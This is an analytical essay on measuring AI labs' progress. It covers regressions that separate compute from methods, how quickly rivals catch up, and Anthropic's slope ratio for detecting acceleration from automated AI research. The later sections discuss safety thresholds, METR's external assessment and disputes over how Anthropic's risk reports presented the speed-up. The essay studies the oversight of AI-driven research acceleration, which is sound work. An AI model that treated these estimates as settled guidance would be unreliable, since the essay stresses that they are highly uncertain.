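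The published table contains errors that affect the main findings. Amin lists GPQA Diamond scores of 66.2% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and 75.9% for V3, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives those figures as MMLU-Pro results. The GPQA Diamond scores in that report are 41.3% and 59.1%. Amin lists 74.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's system card gives 89.9%. For Llama 4 Maverick, Amin lists 84.8%, but the reported score that Epoch AI used in its comparison was 69.8%.

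Correcting these four values and fitting the line again changes the results considerably:

| Result | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between coding and science | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Slope of the line | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Remainder for DeepSeek-V2.5 | +11.2 | −3.8 |
| Remainder for DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.7 | −5.2 |
| Remainder for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −13.1 | +1.2 |

DeepSeek's shift from reasoning towards coding therefore disappears, as does the largest of the three swings towards coding that Amin attributes to Anthropic. Amin also reports that the slope for individual labs varies fivefold, from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google, but DeepSeek's slope is 0.67 with the correct science scores.

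Amin also finds that GPT-5.4's higher effort setting raises the remainder by 7.8 points, but the comparison lacks a separate coding score for each setting. Both rows use 77.2%, so the whole difference in science scores goes into the remainder. GPT-5.4's coding score may well have risen too, since DeepSeek-V4's rose by seven points between its lowest and highest modes.

Coding and science scores tend to rise together across the 34 models, partly because newer models are better at both. The models are also less varied than their number suggests, since 18 come from Anthropic and OpenAI and five labs contribute one each. Showing that labs differ requires more evidence than this, and some exists for Anthropic. In Amin's data, its models lean towards coding even after the corrections, by an average of 4.7 points instead of 6.9. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms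 at math* (2026) uses several benchmarks for each skill and finds a similar pattern, and the advantage in software engineering lasts through most generations of Claude.

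## Separating compute, shared methods and a lab's own methods

A lab that gains more than its peers may have found better methods, or it may have used more computing power. Benchmark scores alone can't separate the two, which matters for judging whether rivals could catch up by spending more. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate them using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and concluded that computing power drove most of the progress at the frontier. Computing power was probably the largest single cause of the gain they examined, but its share depends on rough estimates. A lab's own methods are harder to measure, partly because rivals can adopt them within months.

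### How the regression divides a score

Each model in the data has a score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and an estimate of its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The researchers then fitted this equation:

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

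The second term means that a model with ten times the training compute scores 0.79 logits higher, other things being equal. The period effect is the advantage, after allowing for compute, that all models from one period share over those from the first period. It represents methods that spread across the field. There are three periods, each lasting nine months to a year.

The developer effect, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", is the constant advantage of one developer's models over those of small developers. Ten well-known developers each have their own effect, and the rest fall into three groups by model size. The model effect is whatever remains, including specialisation, luck and errors in the data.

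Any effect in logits can be converted into the extra compute that would have raised the score by the same amount:

compute multiple = 10^(effect / 0.79)

The effect for the last period is 0.69 logits, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.87, or about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a similar model from late 2024. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 logits is equivalent to 2.3 times the compute, and Microsoft's effect of 1.41 logits is equivalent to about 61 times.

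The period effect is 0.70 logits for the middle period, which ended in June 2024, and 0.69 for the last. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that shared methods improved greatly and then stopped improving. But the main data leave out reasoning models, the biggest change of late 2024, because the researchers didn't know how much computation those models used while answering.

### Compute at the frontier

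The best model was Llama 2 70B in the first period and GPT-4.5 in the last. By the researchers' figures, training compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 operations, a factor of about 5,000. At 0.79 logits per tenfold increase, that corresponds to a gain of 2.9 logits, more than the whole gain of 2.5.

Shared methods added 0.7 logits, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects added 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3 because Llama 2 did better than the equation predicts for a Meta model of its size and date, and GPT-4.5 did worse than it predicts for an OpenAI model.

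The paper's best-known result, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, is about the level of a score rather than the gain. The researchers added up the parts of each model's score and calculated compute's share, which was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients imply a starting point of about 10^18 operations, which is tiny by current standards. Starting at 10^21 would lower the shares to about 62% and 84%. Breaking down the gain avoids this problem because the starting point cancels out.

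### Why efficient developers don't necessarily lead

The frontier can depend mostly on compute even if developers differ 61-fold in efficiency. That difference corresponds to 1.4 logits, about half of what a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds, so an efficient developer can still score below one that uses far more compute.

The leading labs are also much closer to one another than the 61-fold figure suggests. Their estimated effects are 0.89 logits for xAI, 0.81 for OpenAI, 0.74 for Anthropic and 0.63 for Google. The gap between xAI and Google equals the effect of about doubling compute. The standard errors for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are around 0.7, so the estimates are too imprecise to show that these labs are more efficient than small developers or to rank them.

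The highest multiples belong to Microsoft and Nvidia, which are known for small, efficient models. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute a major developer needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared methods and the developer effect contributed about equally to this reduction.

Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. The compute formula leaves out the operations used to train the larger model, so some of Nvidia's apparent efficiency comes from uncounted compute.

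Models from the same developer vary widely too. After the adjustments for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a test of hard mathematics problems, the ratio is 186. One unusually strong release is therefore weak evidence that a developer has better methods in general. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and model-specific effects account for 47%.

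### Checking the compute figures

Developers of closed models rarely publish their size or training data. For 16 large models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is about 4 × 10^27 operations, about ten times the 3.8 × 10^26 in Epoch AI's data. The two sources agree on Llama 2, for which Meta disclosed the parameter count and the amount of training data.

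The value of extra compute is uncertain as well. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, a tenfold increase adds only 0.47 logits instead of 0.79. Perhaps compute brings smaller gains at large scale, but errors in the compute estimates would also flatten the slope. The table recalculates the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 with each change and with both. (Rounding makes some columns add up to slightly more than the total.)

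| Part of the gain, in logits | As published | With Epoch AI's compute for GPT-4.5 | With coefficients from larger models | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Shared methods | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Developer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Compute makes the largest positive contribution in every column, but its share ranges from about half of the gain to more than 100%. The calculation is rough because correcting the compute figures would also change the coefficients.

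The 7.5-fold estimate of shared progress is just as sensitive. It falls to 2.2-fold among the 122 models from major developers, where the period effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and rises to about 51-fold among the larger half of those models. The period effect in that half is only slightly larger than in the full data (0.80 against 0.69 logits), but dividing it by a smaller slope gives a much larger multiple. It is therefore safer to compare such results in logits than in compute multiples.

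Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 estimated models and again found that compute dominated. In that version, the best model is DeepSeek-V3, with 10^25.8 operations. Epoch AI gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a nineteenth as much. The figures differ because the formula behind the higher one counts all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

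With Epoch AI's figure, compute accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8-logit gain from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, instead of the 1.5 that the researchers report. Most of the gain would then come from better methods, so the check supports the main conclusion less than it seems to.

Comparing two models gives the same impression. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 has an index of 137.2, and GPT-4.5, released a month earlier, has 137.7. Their uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, yet by an estimate GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as much training compute. Even if that estimate is several times too high, DeepSeek needed far less compute to come close to OpenAI's largest model of the time. The comparison can't show whether DeepSeek invented the methods that made this possible.

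### A developer effect that never changes

The regression estimates one effect per developer for the whole period from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's effect, 0.81 logits, is included in the predicted scores of both GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so it cancels out in a comparison of the two. If OpenAI's methods improved between those releases, the model effects would include that improvement, along with luck and errors in the compute figures.

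Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the model effects include such changes, and that they have too few models to estimate the changes separately. The developer effect can therefore help show which developers are usually efficient, but not how much of a lab's latest gain came from its own new methods.

To remove compute from a lab's own advance, one can apply the slope directly:

own advance from methods = own advance − slope × log₁₀(lab's compute growth / rivals' compute growth)

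Westmere, the imaginary lab of the previous section, gained 0.18 logits more than the leave-one-out mean of its rivals. Suppose it used eight times as much compute for its new model as for its old one, while its rivals typically used five times as much. With a slope of 0.79, the difference in compute growth is worth 0.16 logits, which leaves 0.02 for methods. With the slope of 0.47 for larger models, about 0.08 is left. (Both slopes come from MMLU-Pro, and another benchmark would need its own.)

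Whether to make this subtraction depends on the question. If a government wants to know whether a well-funded newcomer could match Westmere, it should treat compute and methods separately, because money buys compute more easily than methods. If an investor wants to know which lab is pulling ahead, compute should count as part of the lab's own advance, because raising money, securing chips and building data centres are achievements too. Mertens and colleagues argue that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

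Compute and methods also can't be cleanly separated. Training a model on ten times as many chips can require new engineering, and a lab with promising methods can more easily raise money for chips. The regression attributes the resulting gain to compute in both cases. It also assumes that better methods improve small and large models by the same number of logits. When the researchers let the effect of compute vary over time, it rose from 0.64 logits per tenfold increase in compute in the first period to 0.80 in the last. The change was not statistically significant, but the data are too imprecise to rule out a real change.

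### Spending more on each answer

A model can also score higher by using more computation after training, for example by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how much progress is associated with such spending. For models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025, they calculated the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the price per token. They then measured the yearly rise in scores both with and without holding cost fixed.

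| Models, GPQA Diamond | Observations | Logits gained per year | At a fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that no earlier model beat on both score and price | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| All models | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Those with the best score to date | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row is the source of the finding that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond goes with higher spending. For the same kind of model, holding cost fixed lowered the trend by about 20% on SWE-bench Verified and about 15% on a mathematics test. The researchers suggest that training by trial and error, which doesn't directly make answers more expensive, may have contributed more to progress on those two tests.

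The last row is an exception, because holding cost fixed made no difference for models that set a new record. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but labs promote these releases most heavily, so one can't simply halve a flagship model's gain.

Price is also an imperfect measure of computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware costs for the same performance fall by 30% a year, so a fixed budget buys more computation over time. The 0.68 logits therefore reflect both cheaper hardware and better methods. Extra spending helps only if the model can use the added computation; paying for longer answers from GPT-4, for example, would not have turned it into a reasoning model.

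Spending affects comparisons between labs only if it grew faster at some labs than at others. If Westmere's new model costs ten times as much per question as its old one and the same is true of its rivals' models, the increase is part of the shared trend. If only Westmere's costs rose, its rivals may be able to match some of its 0.18 logits by charging more.

### When a method spreads

The regression can distinguish a lab's own methods from shared ones only until rivals adopt them. Suppose a lab invents a method that adds 0.4 logits to any model, and every rival adopts it four months later. If labs release models at a steady rate, the inventor's average advantage over a nine-month period is 0.4 × 4/9, or 0.18 logits. Over the 30 months of data that Mertens and colleagues used, it is 0.4 × 4/30, or 0.05 logits, and the fixed developer effect would include only that amount. Once the method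 has spread, its benefit is counted in the period effect, which is the same for every lab.

A lab that copies can look more inventive than the lab it copied from. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher model". The new model needs less training compute of its own to reach a given score, which raises its developer's estimated efficiency. If the teacher belongs to a rival, part of the developer's "secret sauce" is the rival's work. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the things that a developer effect may reflect.

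Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a method that spread. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its benchmark scores in January 2025, about 4.3 months later, according to *How far behind are open models*. On Epoch AI's index, o1 kept the overall lead for just over three months, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model.

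Since o1-preview appeared, frontier scores have risen 8 index points a year faster than the scores of models without reasoning. If reasoning is responsible for most of that difference, a method that OpenAI introduced is now a large part of the shared trend. Subtracting that trend from OpenAI's later gains would then remove some of the improvement that came from its own method.

Crediting OpenAI with all 8 points would also be wrong, because other labs have improved the method and some would probably have found it without OpenAI's example. The inventor's contribution is better described as how much sooner the progress came because of its work, which nobody can observe directly.

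A lab can catch up with a rival quickly without copying it. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, an "Opus-like model", within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that nobody has suggested it borrowed from Opus. A week would hardly have been long enough to do so. GLM-5 was also less capable than Opus 4.6. In Epoch AI's data it has an index of 146.6, against 155.3 for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's o3 had passed GLM-5's level ten months earlier.

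American companies and agencies have accused Chinese labs of relying on distillation. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, replied that its K3 model improved because of original changes to the architecture, according to the commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 also points out that Moonshot released a better model, K3.1 Pro, after American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation.

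That is reasonable evidence against the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on copying. It can't show how much K3.1 Pro relied on other labs' work, since the defences may have been incomplete and Moonshot could still have learned from published research. A single model can also benefit from both architecture and distillation.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Estimates from 2026 put other models about two to ten months behind the frontier. Most of these estimates are for open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method. It measures the time between the public release of a model's weights and the earlier release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score on an index by Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for every day in a period, but counts an open model as level if the closed model is not significantly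 better.

*How far behind are open models* instead measures how long open models took to pass fixed scores on 17 benchmarks, and separates public benchmarks from those with secret questions. Two government bodies ran the models themselves: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

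| Measured by | Models that trail | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights became public in November | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
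| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Some of these differences come from definitions. Epoch AI's average would be six months instead of four if an open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Kimi's 64 days would be about 53 if the count started at its launch in October, before the weights were public. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because a model falls further behind every day until its developer releases a better one.

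The choice of benchmarks makes a bigger difference. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matches models from about two months earlier, while in CAISI's tests it matches GPT-5, from about eight months earlier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's technical paper gives a lag of three to six months.

DeepSeek's scores seem to have been accurate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, where the model scored 90%, one point below Claude Opus 4.6. But on a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 60%. Across all the tests, which CAISI had chosen in advance, Opus had about three times the odds of solving a given task, a lead of 1.1 logits.

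Private tests can also overstate the gap. *How far behind are open models* warns that testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work slightly worse than the developer's own. Public scores still probably make rivals look closer than they are, so a peer comparison based on them would understate the leading lab's advance.

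Leads among the top closed labs are even shorter. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year. Since another model overtook it in early 2024, the top model has changed 17 times and a typical leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the top models' scores often differ by less than the margin of error.

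Differences between countries last longer. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. If compute matters as much as Mertens and colleagues believe, a lab could adopt every new method immediately and still stay behind because it has fewer chips. The catch-up times therefore measure how long a lead in scores lasts, and methods may spread faster than that.

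The window for measuring a peer-adjusted gain should be short compared with these times. Westmere's window is eight months, long enough for rivals to have adopted a method that Westmere introduced at the start. Comparing models soon after each release would preserve more of the inventor's lead, but fewer rivals would have new models to compare.

An experiment can measure a method's value without comparing a lab to its peers. Researchers train two models that are identical except for the method and compare their scores. The result does not depend on how many labs have since adopted the method. Outsiders can run this experiment only for methods they know about, and usually only with models much smaller than the leading ones.

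## Judging a lab against its own past

A lab is speeding up if it is improving faster than it used to, which comparisons with rivals can't show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April report on the model's capabilities and safety, compared the company's pace with its own past. By that measure, Anthropic's models were improving at least 1.86 times as fast as before. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October and put the figure at about two. It is less certain whether rivals also sped up, and how much of the acceleration came from AI doing AI research.

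### The slope ratio

Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI values aren't comparable with those on Epoch AI's index.

Anthropic plots its own models by date and keeps only those that set a new company record, each at its best setting. It then splits the plot at one of these models, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the slopes:

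slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before it

A lab with a steady pace has a ratio of 1. Anthropic tried the three models before Mythos Preview as breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The 1.86 comes from splitting the plot at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The slope rises there from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the jump.

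The range is wide because the later line depends heavily on one model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated that it was 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Suppose Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, were exactly on that trend. A new line starting at Opus 4.5, about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, must also pass near Opus 4.6, and would be roughly 1.9 times as steep as the old one. A line starting at Opus 4.6 would rise the same extra 5.8 points in only two months, so it would be about 3.6 times as steep.

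The trend up to Opus 4.6 rested on only eight models, which made the estimate less stable. Anthropic argues that these models had followed a straight line closely enough for a real departure to be visible. It tested the ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index for each past release date using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had at first looked like a break in the trend.

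The upward bend is more certain than its size. Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable, but concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's index value has a wide margin of error. The ratio of slopes is also meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the index, which benchmark scores can't establish.

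### Four reasons for not crediting AI

The ratio matters because, in April, one of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling, caused by automating AI research. The fear is a feedback loop in which better models speed up the development of still better ones.

Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out a speedup from AI, since an unchanged overall pace would suggest that there isn't one. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because AI could be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, for instance if the easy ideas had run out. When the ratio rises, Anthropic has to look for the cause. It gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

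The first argument is that people made the advances. Anthropic interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify and found that they had received no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details are commercially sensitive. METR later found that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, which partly supports Anthropic's argument.

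Anthropic's second reason is that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the slope can't show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. This is correct, but it only shows that the bend isn't evidence against Mythos Preview in particular. The earlier models may still have accelerated Anthropic's research.

The third reason is that progress doesn't speed up by the same factor as researchers do. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But they also need computing power to test their ideas, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, a fourfold gain would raise it by only about 30%.

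That result depends heavily on the 40-fold estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a much lower figure:

1. A model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, so between fourfold and ninefold.

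On these assumptions, a fourfold increase in staff productivity would make progress 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Anthropic's third reason would then be weak, at least if its staff were really four times as productive.

They may not have been. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, one straightforward reading of the claim is that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could work four hours for every real one. The author thinks this very unlikely. A July note by METR (2026) shows why a large increase in coding need not make a researcher equally more productive. It uses a standard formula from economics:

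research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time a researcher spends on coding. If that share is 40% and AI increases the amount of code eightfold without helping with anything else, output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. A smaller uplift would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion, even with Cotra's assumptions.

The fourth reason is that reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview did not hold up. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several large research contributions. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic admits that it focused on positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody reported. AI could also speed up research by saving a little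 time on many tasks, without making any major discovery.

Of the four, the interviews bear most directly on the cause of the bend, and the productivity estimate puts an upper limit on how much AI could have contributed. But outsiders can't check the interviews, and the limit is only as reliable as the assumed link between productivity and progress. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

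### A single jump or a faster pace

One unusually good model could mean a single jump or a lasting increase in pace, and later models can show which it was. After a single jump, the trend would continue at its old slope, 5.8 points higher. Measured over a full year from the breakpoint, the ratio would be (13.6 + 5.8)/13.6, or about 1.4, and over two years it would fall to 1.2. If the pace had doubled, the ratio would stay near 2.

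The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was 1.0 point above the old trend line according to Anthropic's system card, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. At 13.6 points a year, these leads equal about 0.9 and 5.1 months of progress. The smaller lead doesn't show that Anthropic had slowed down, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and arrived only days later. Opus 4.7 also didn't change the slope ratio, because the calculation ignores models that don't set a record.

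In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described their capabilities in AI research as on the expected trendline. This is very unlikely to mean the trendline from before Mythos Preview. That line would have risen by about 2.3 points between April and June, so Mythos Preview would still have been 3.5 points above it, and Anthropic considered Mythos 5 more capable than Mythos Preview. If the expected trendline already included the jump at Mythos Preview, being on it could mean that the faster pace had continued.

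In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and did not cross the acceleration threshold. The signs of acceleration grew stronger in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new risk report described signs of acceleration in models' ability to do research automatically. The risk report also covered Model 2, an unreleased model. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the AECI, or about a month of progress, though he suspects the index understated its abilities.

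Anthropic's published estimates then rose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports at least 1.5 in the September card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Adding recent unreleased models raises the ratio to 1.9, which makes it hard to argue that the pace jumped once at Mythos Preview and then stayed the same. He observes that someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

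A jump may still explain part of the ratio. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart that METR published in November and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. If the old pace was 15 points a year, that slope would add about 24 points next year, while a ratio of 1.9 with no jump would add about 29.

Adding unreleased models can also bias the ratio upward if the earlier line has only released ones, because a lab's best internal model is usually ahead of its best public one. The effect here may be small. By dprkay's reading, two internal models were 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date. Lowering the end of a one-year line by that much would reduce the ratio by about 0.1.

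### Whether rivals sped up too

Anthropic's slope ratio does not measure whether its rivals accelerated, and many labs have recently sped up at the same time. To look for such changes, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It judged each curve by how well the curve predicted later results that were left out of the fit.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best fit on three of the four measures: Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside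 tools, a setting that labs had not emphasised in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

The industry's acceleration is therefore best established for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. A lab that adopted reasoning in those months could have found a slope ratio of 2 or more on these tasks, even if it had only kept up with its rivals.

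An imaginary example shows how much the comparison can change. Suppose Westmere and its three rivals improve at these rates on a capability index:

| Lab | Earlier pace, points a year | Later pace, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westmere | 12 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Rival A | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Rival B | 12 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Rival C | 14 | 23 | 1.6 |
| Average of rivals | 12 | 20 | 1.7 |

Westmere doubled its pace from 12 to 24 points a year, but its rivals' average pace also rose by two-thirds, from 12 to 20. Dividing Westmere's ratio by theirs gives 2/1.67, or 1.2. In points, Westmere went from matching its rivals to gaining four points a year on them, so only a third of its 12-point increase in pace was specific to Westmere. If the rivals had stayed at 12 points a year, the whole increase would have been specific to Westmere.

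The table needs to follow each lab separately because the best score across all labs can start rising faster even if no lab changes its pace. Suppose one lab is at 150 and gains 10 points a year, while another is at 145 and gains 20. The second lab takes the lead after six months, and the best score then rises twice as fast.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar effect in AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased. Todd points out that this would be an acceleration of the industry as a whole only if growth stayed near tenfold once Anthropic had most of the revenue.

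In the year to July 2026, Anthropic gained 19.5 points on Epoch AI's index, while the other five labs listed earlier gained an average of 10.2. The public data don't show whether those five labs accelerated. Comparing slope ratios would also require their gains over a longer earlier period, and the result would be less certain than either ratio alone because it would combine the errors of both.

### METR's assessment

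The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. On the AECI alone, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Part of the earlier period came after the first reasoning models, so the comparison is not only with the slower years before them.

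METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. According to Cotra, staff now informally report a twelvefold uplift from internal models. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold uplift. By that estimate, a twelvefold uplift would raise the pace to about 1.6 times the old one, close to the figure implied by METR's guess. The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on two very rough numbers.

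The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs'. These explanations have opposite implications for the 1.9 figure.

Suppose a lab's index rises 15 points in the year before a breakpoint and 29 points in the year after it, a ratio of 1.9. If the model at the breakpoint should have scored three points higher, the true gains were 18 and 26 points, and the ratio falls to 1.4, so the lab accelerated less than it first seemed. But if rivals that previously held the record had inflated scores, the combined trend started too high, and 1.4 understates the acceleration.

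The slope ratio of 1.4 comes from combined data that include Anthropic's models, so dividing 1.9 by 1.4 would not properly adjust for the other labs' progress. That would require a separate ratio for those labs, ideally one that also covered their unreleased models.

Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders must largely take this on trust. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

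METR had some ties to Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited the assessment and that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies let it use their models for free. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. These ties give some reason for caution, but METR's conclusion was not convenient for a company whose chief executive was calling for slower progress.

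A repeat assessment may be harder. METR found that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's study of public models, also concluded that abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

### Disputes over the risk reports

METR has twice criticised how Anthropic supported its public statements about automated research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. But METR based this view partly on evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, and considered the report's own evidence inadequate.

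One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR thought unlikely to produce well-calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. The report left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. This matters for the slope ratio because a model that can't replace researchers may still be speeding them up.

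The August risk report led to a dispute about the size of the speed-up from AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in the public version, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

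METR had the better argument. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public wording suggested a precision that Anthropic did not have. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

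### Why a safety threshold uses total speed

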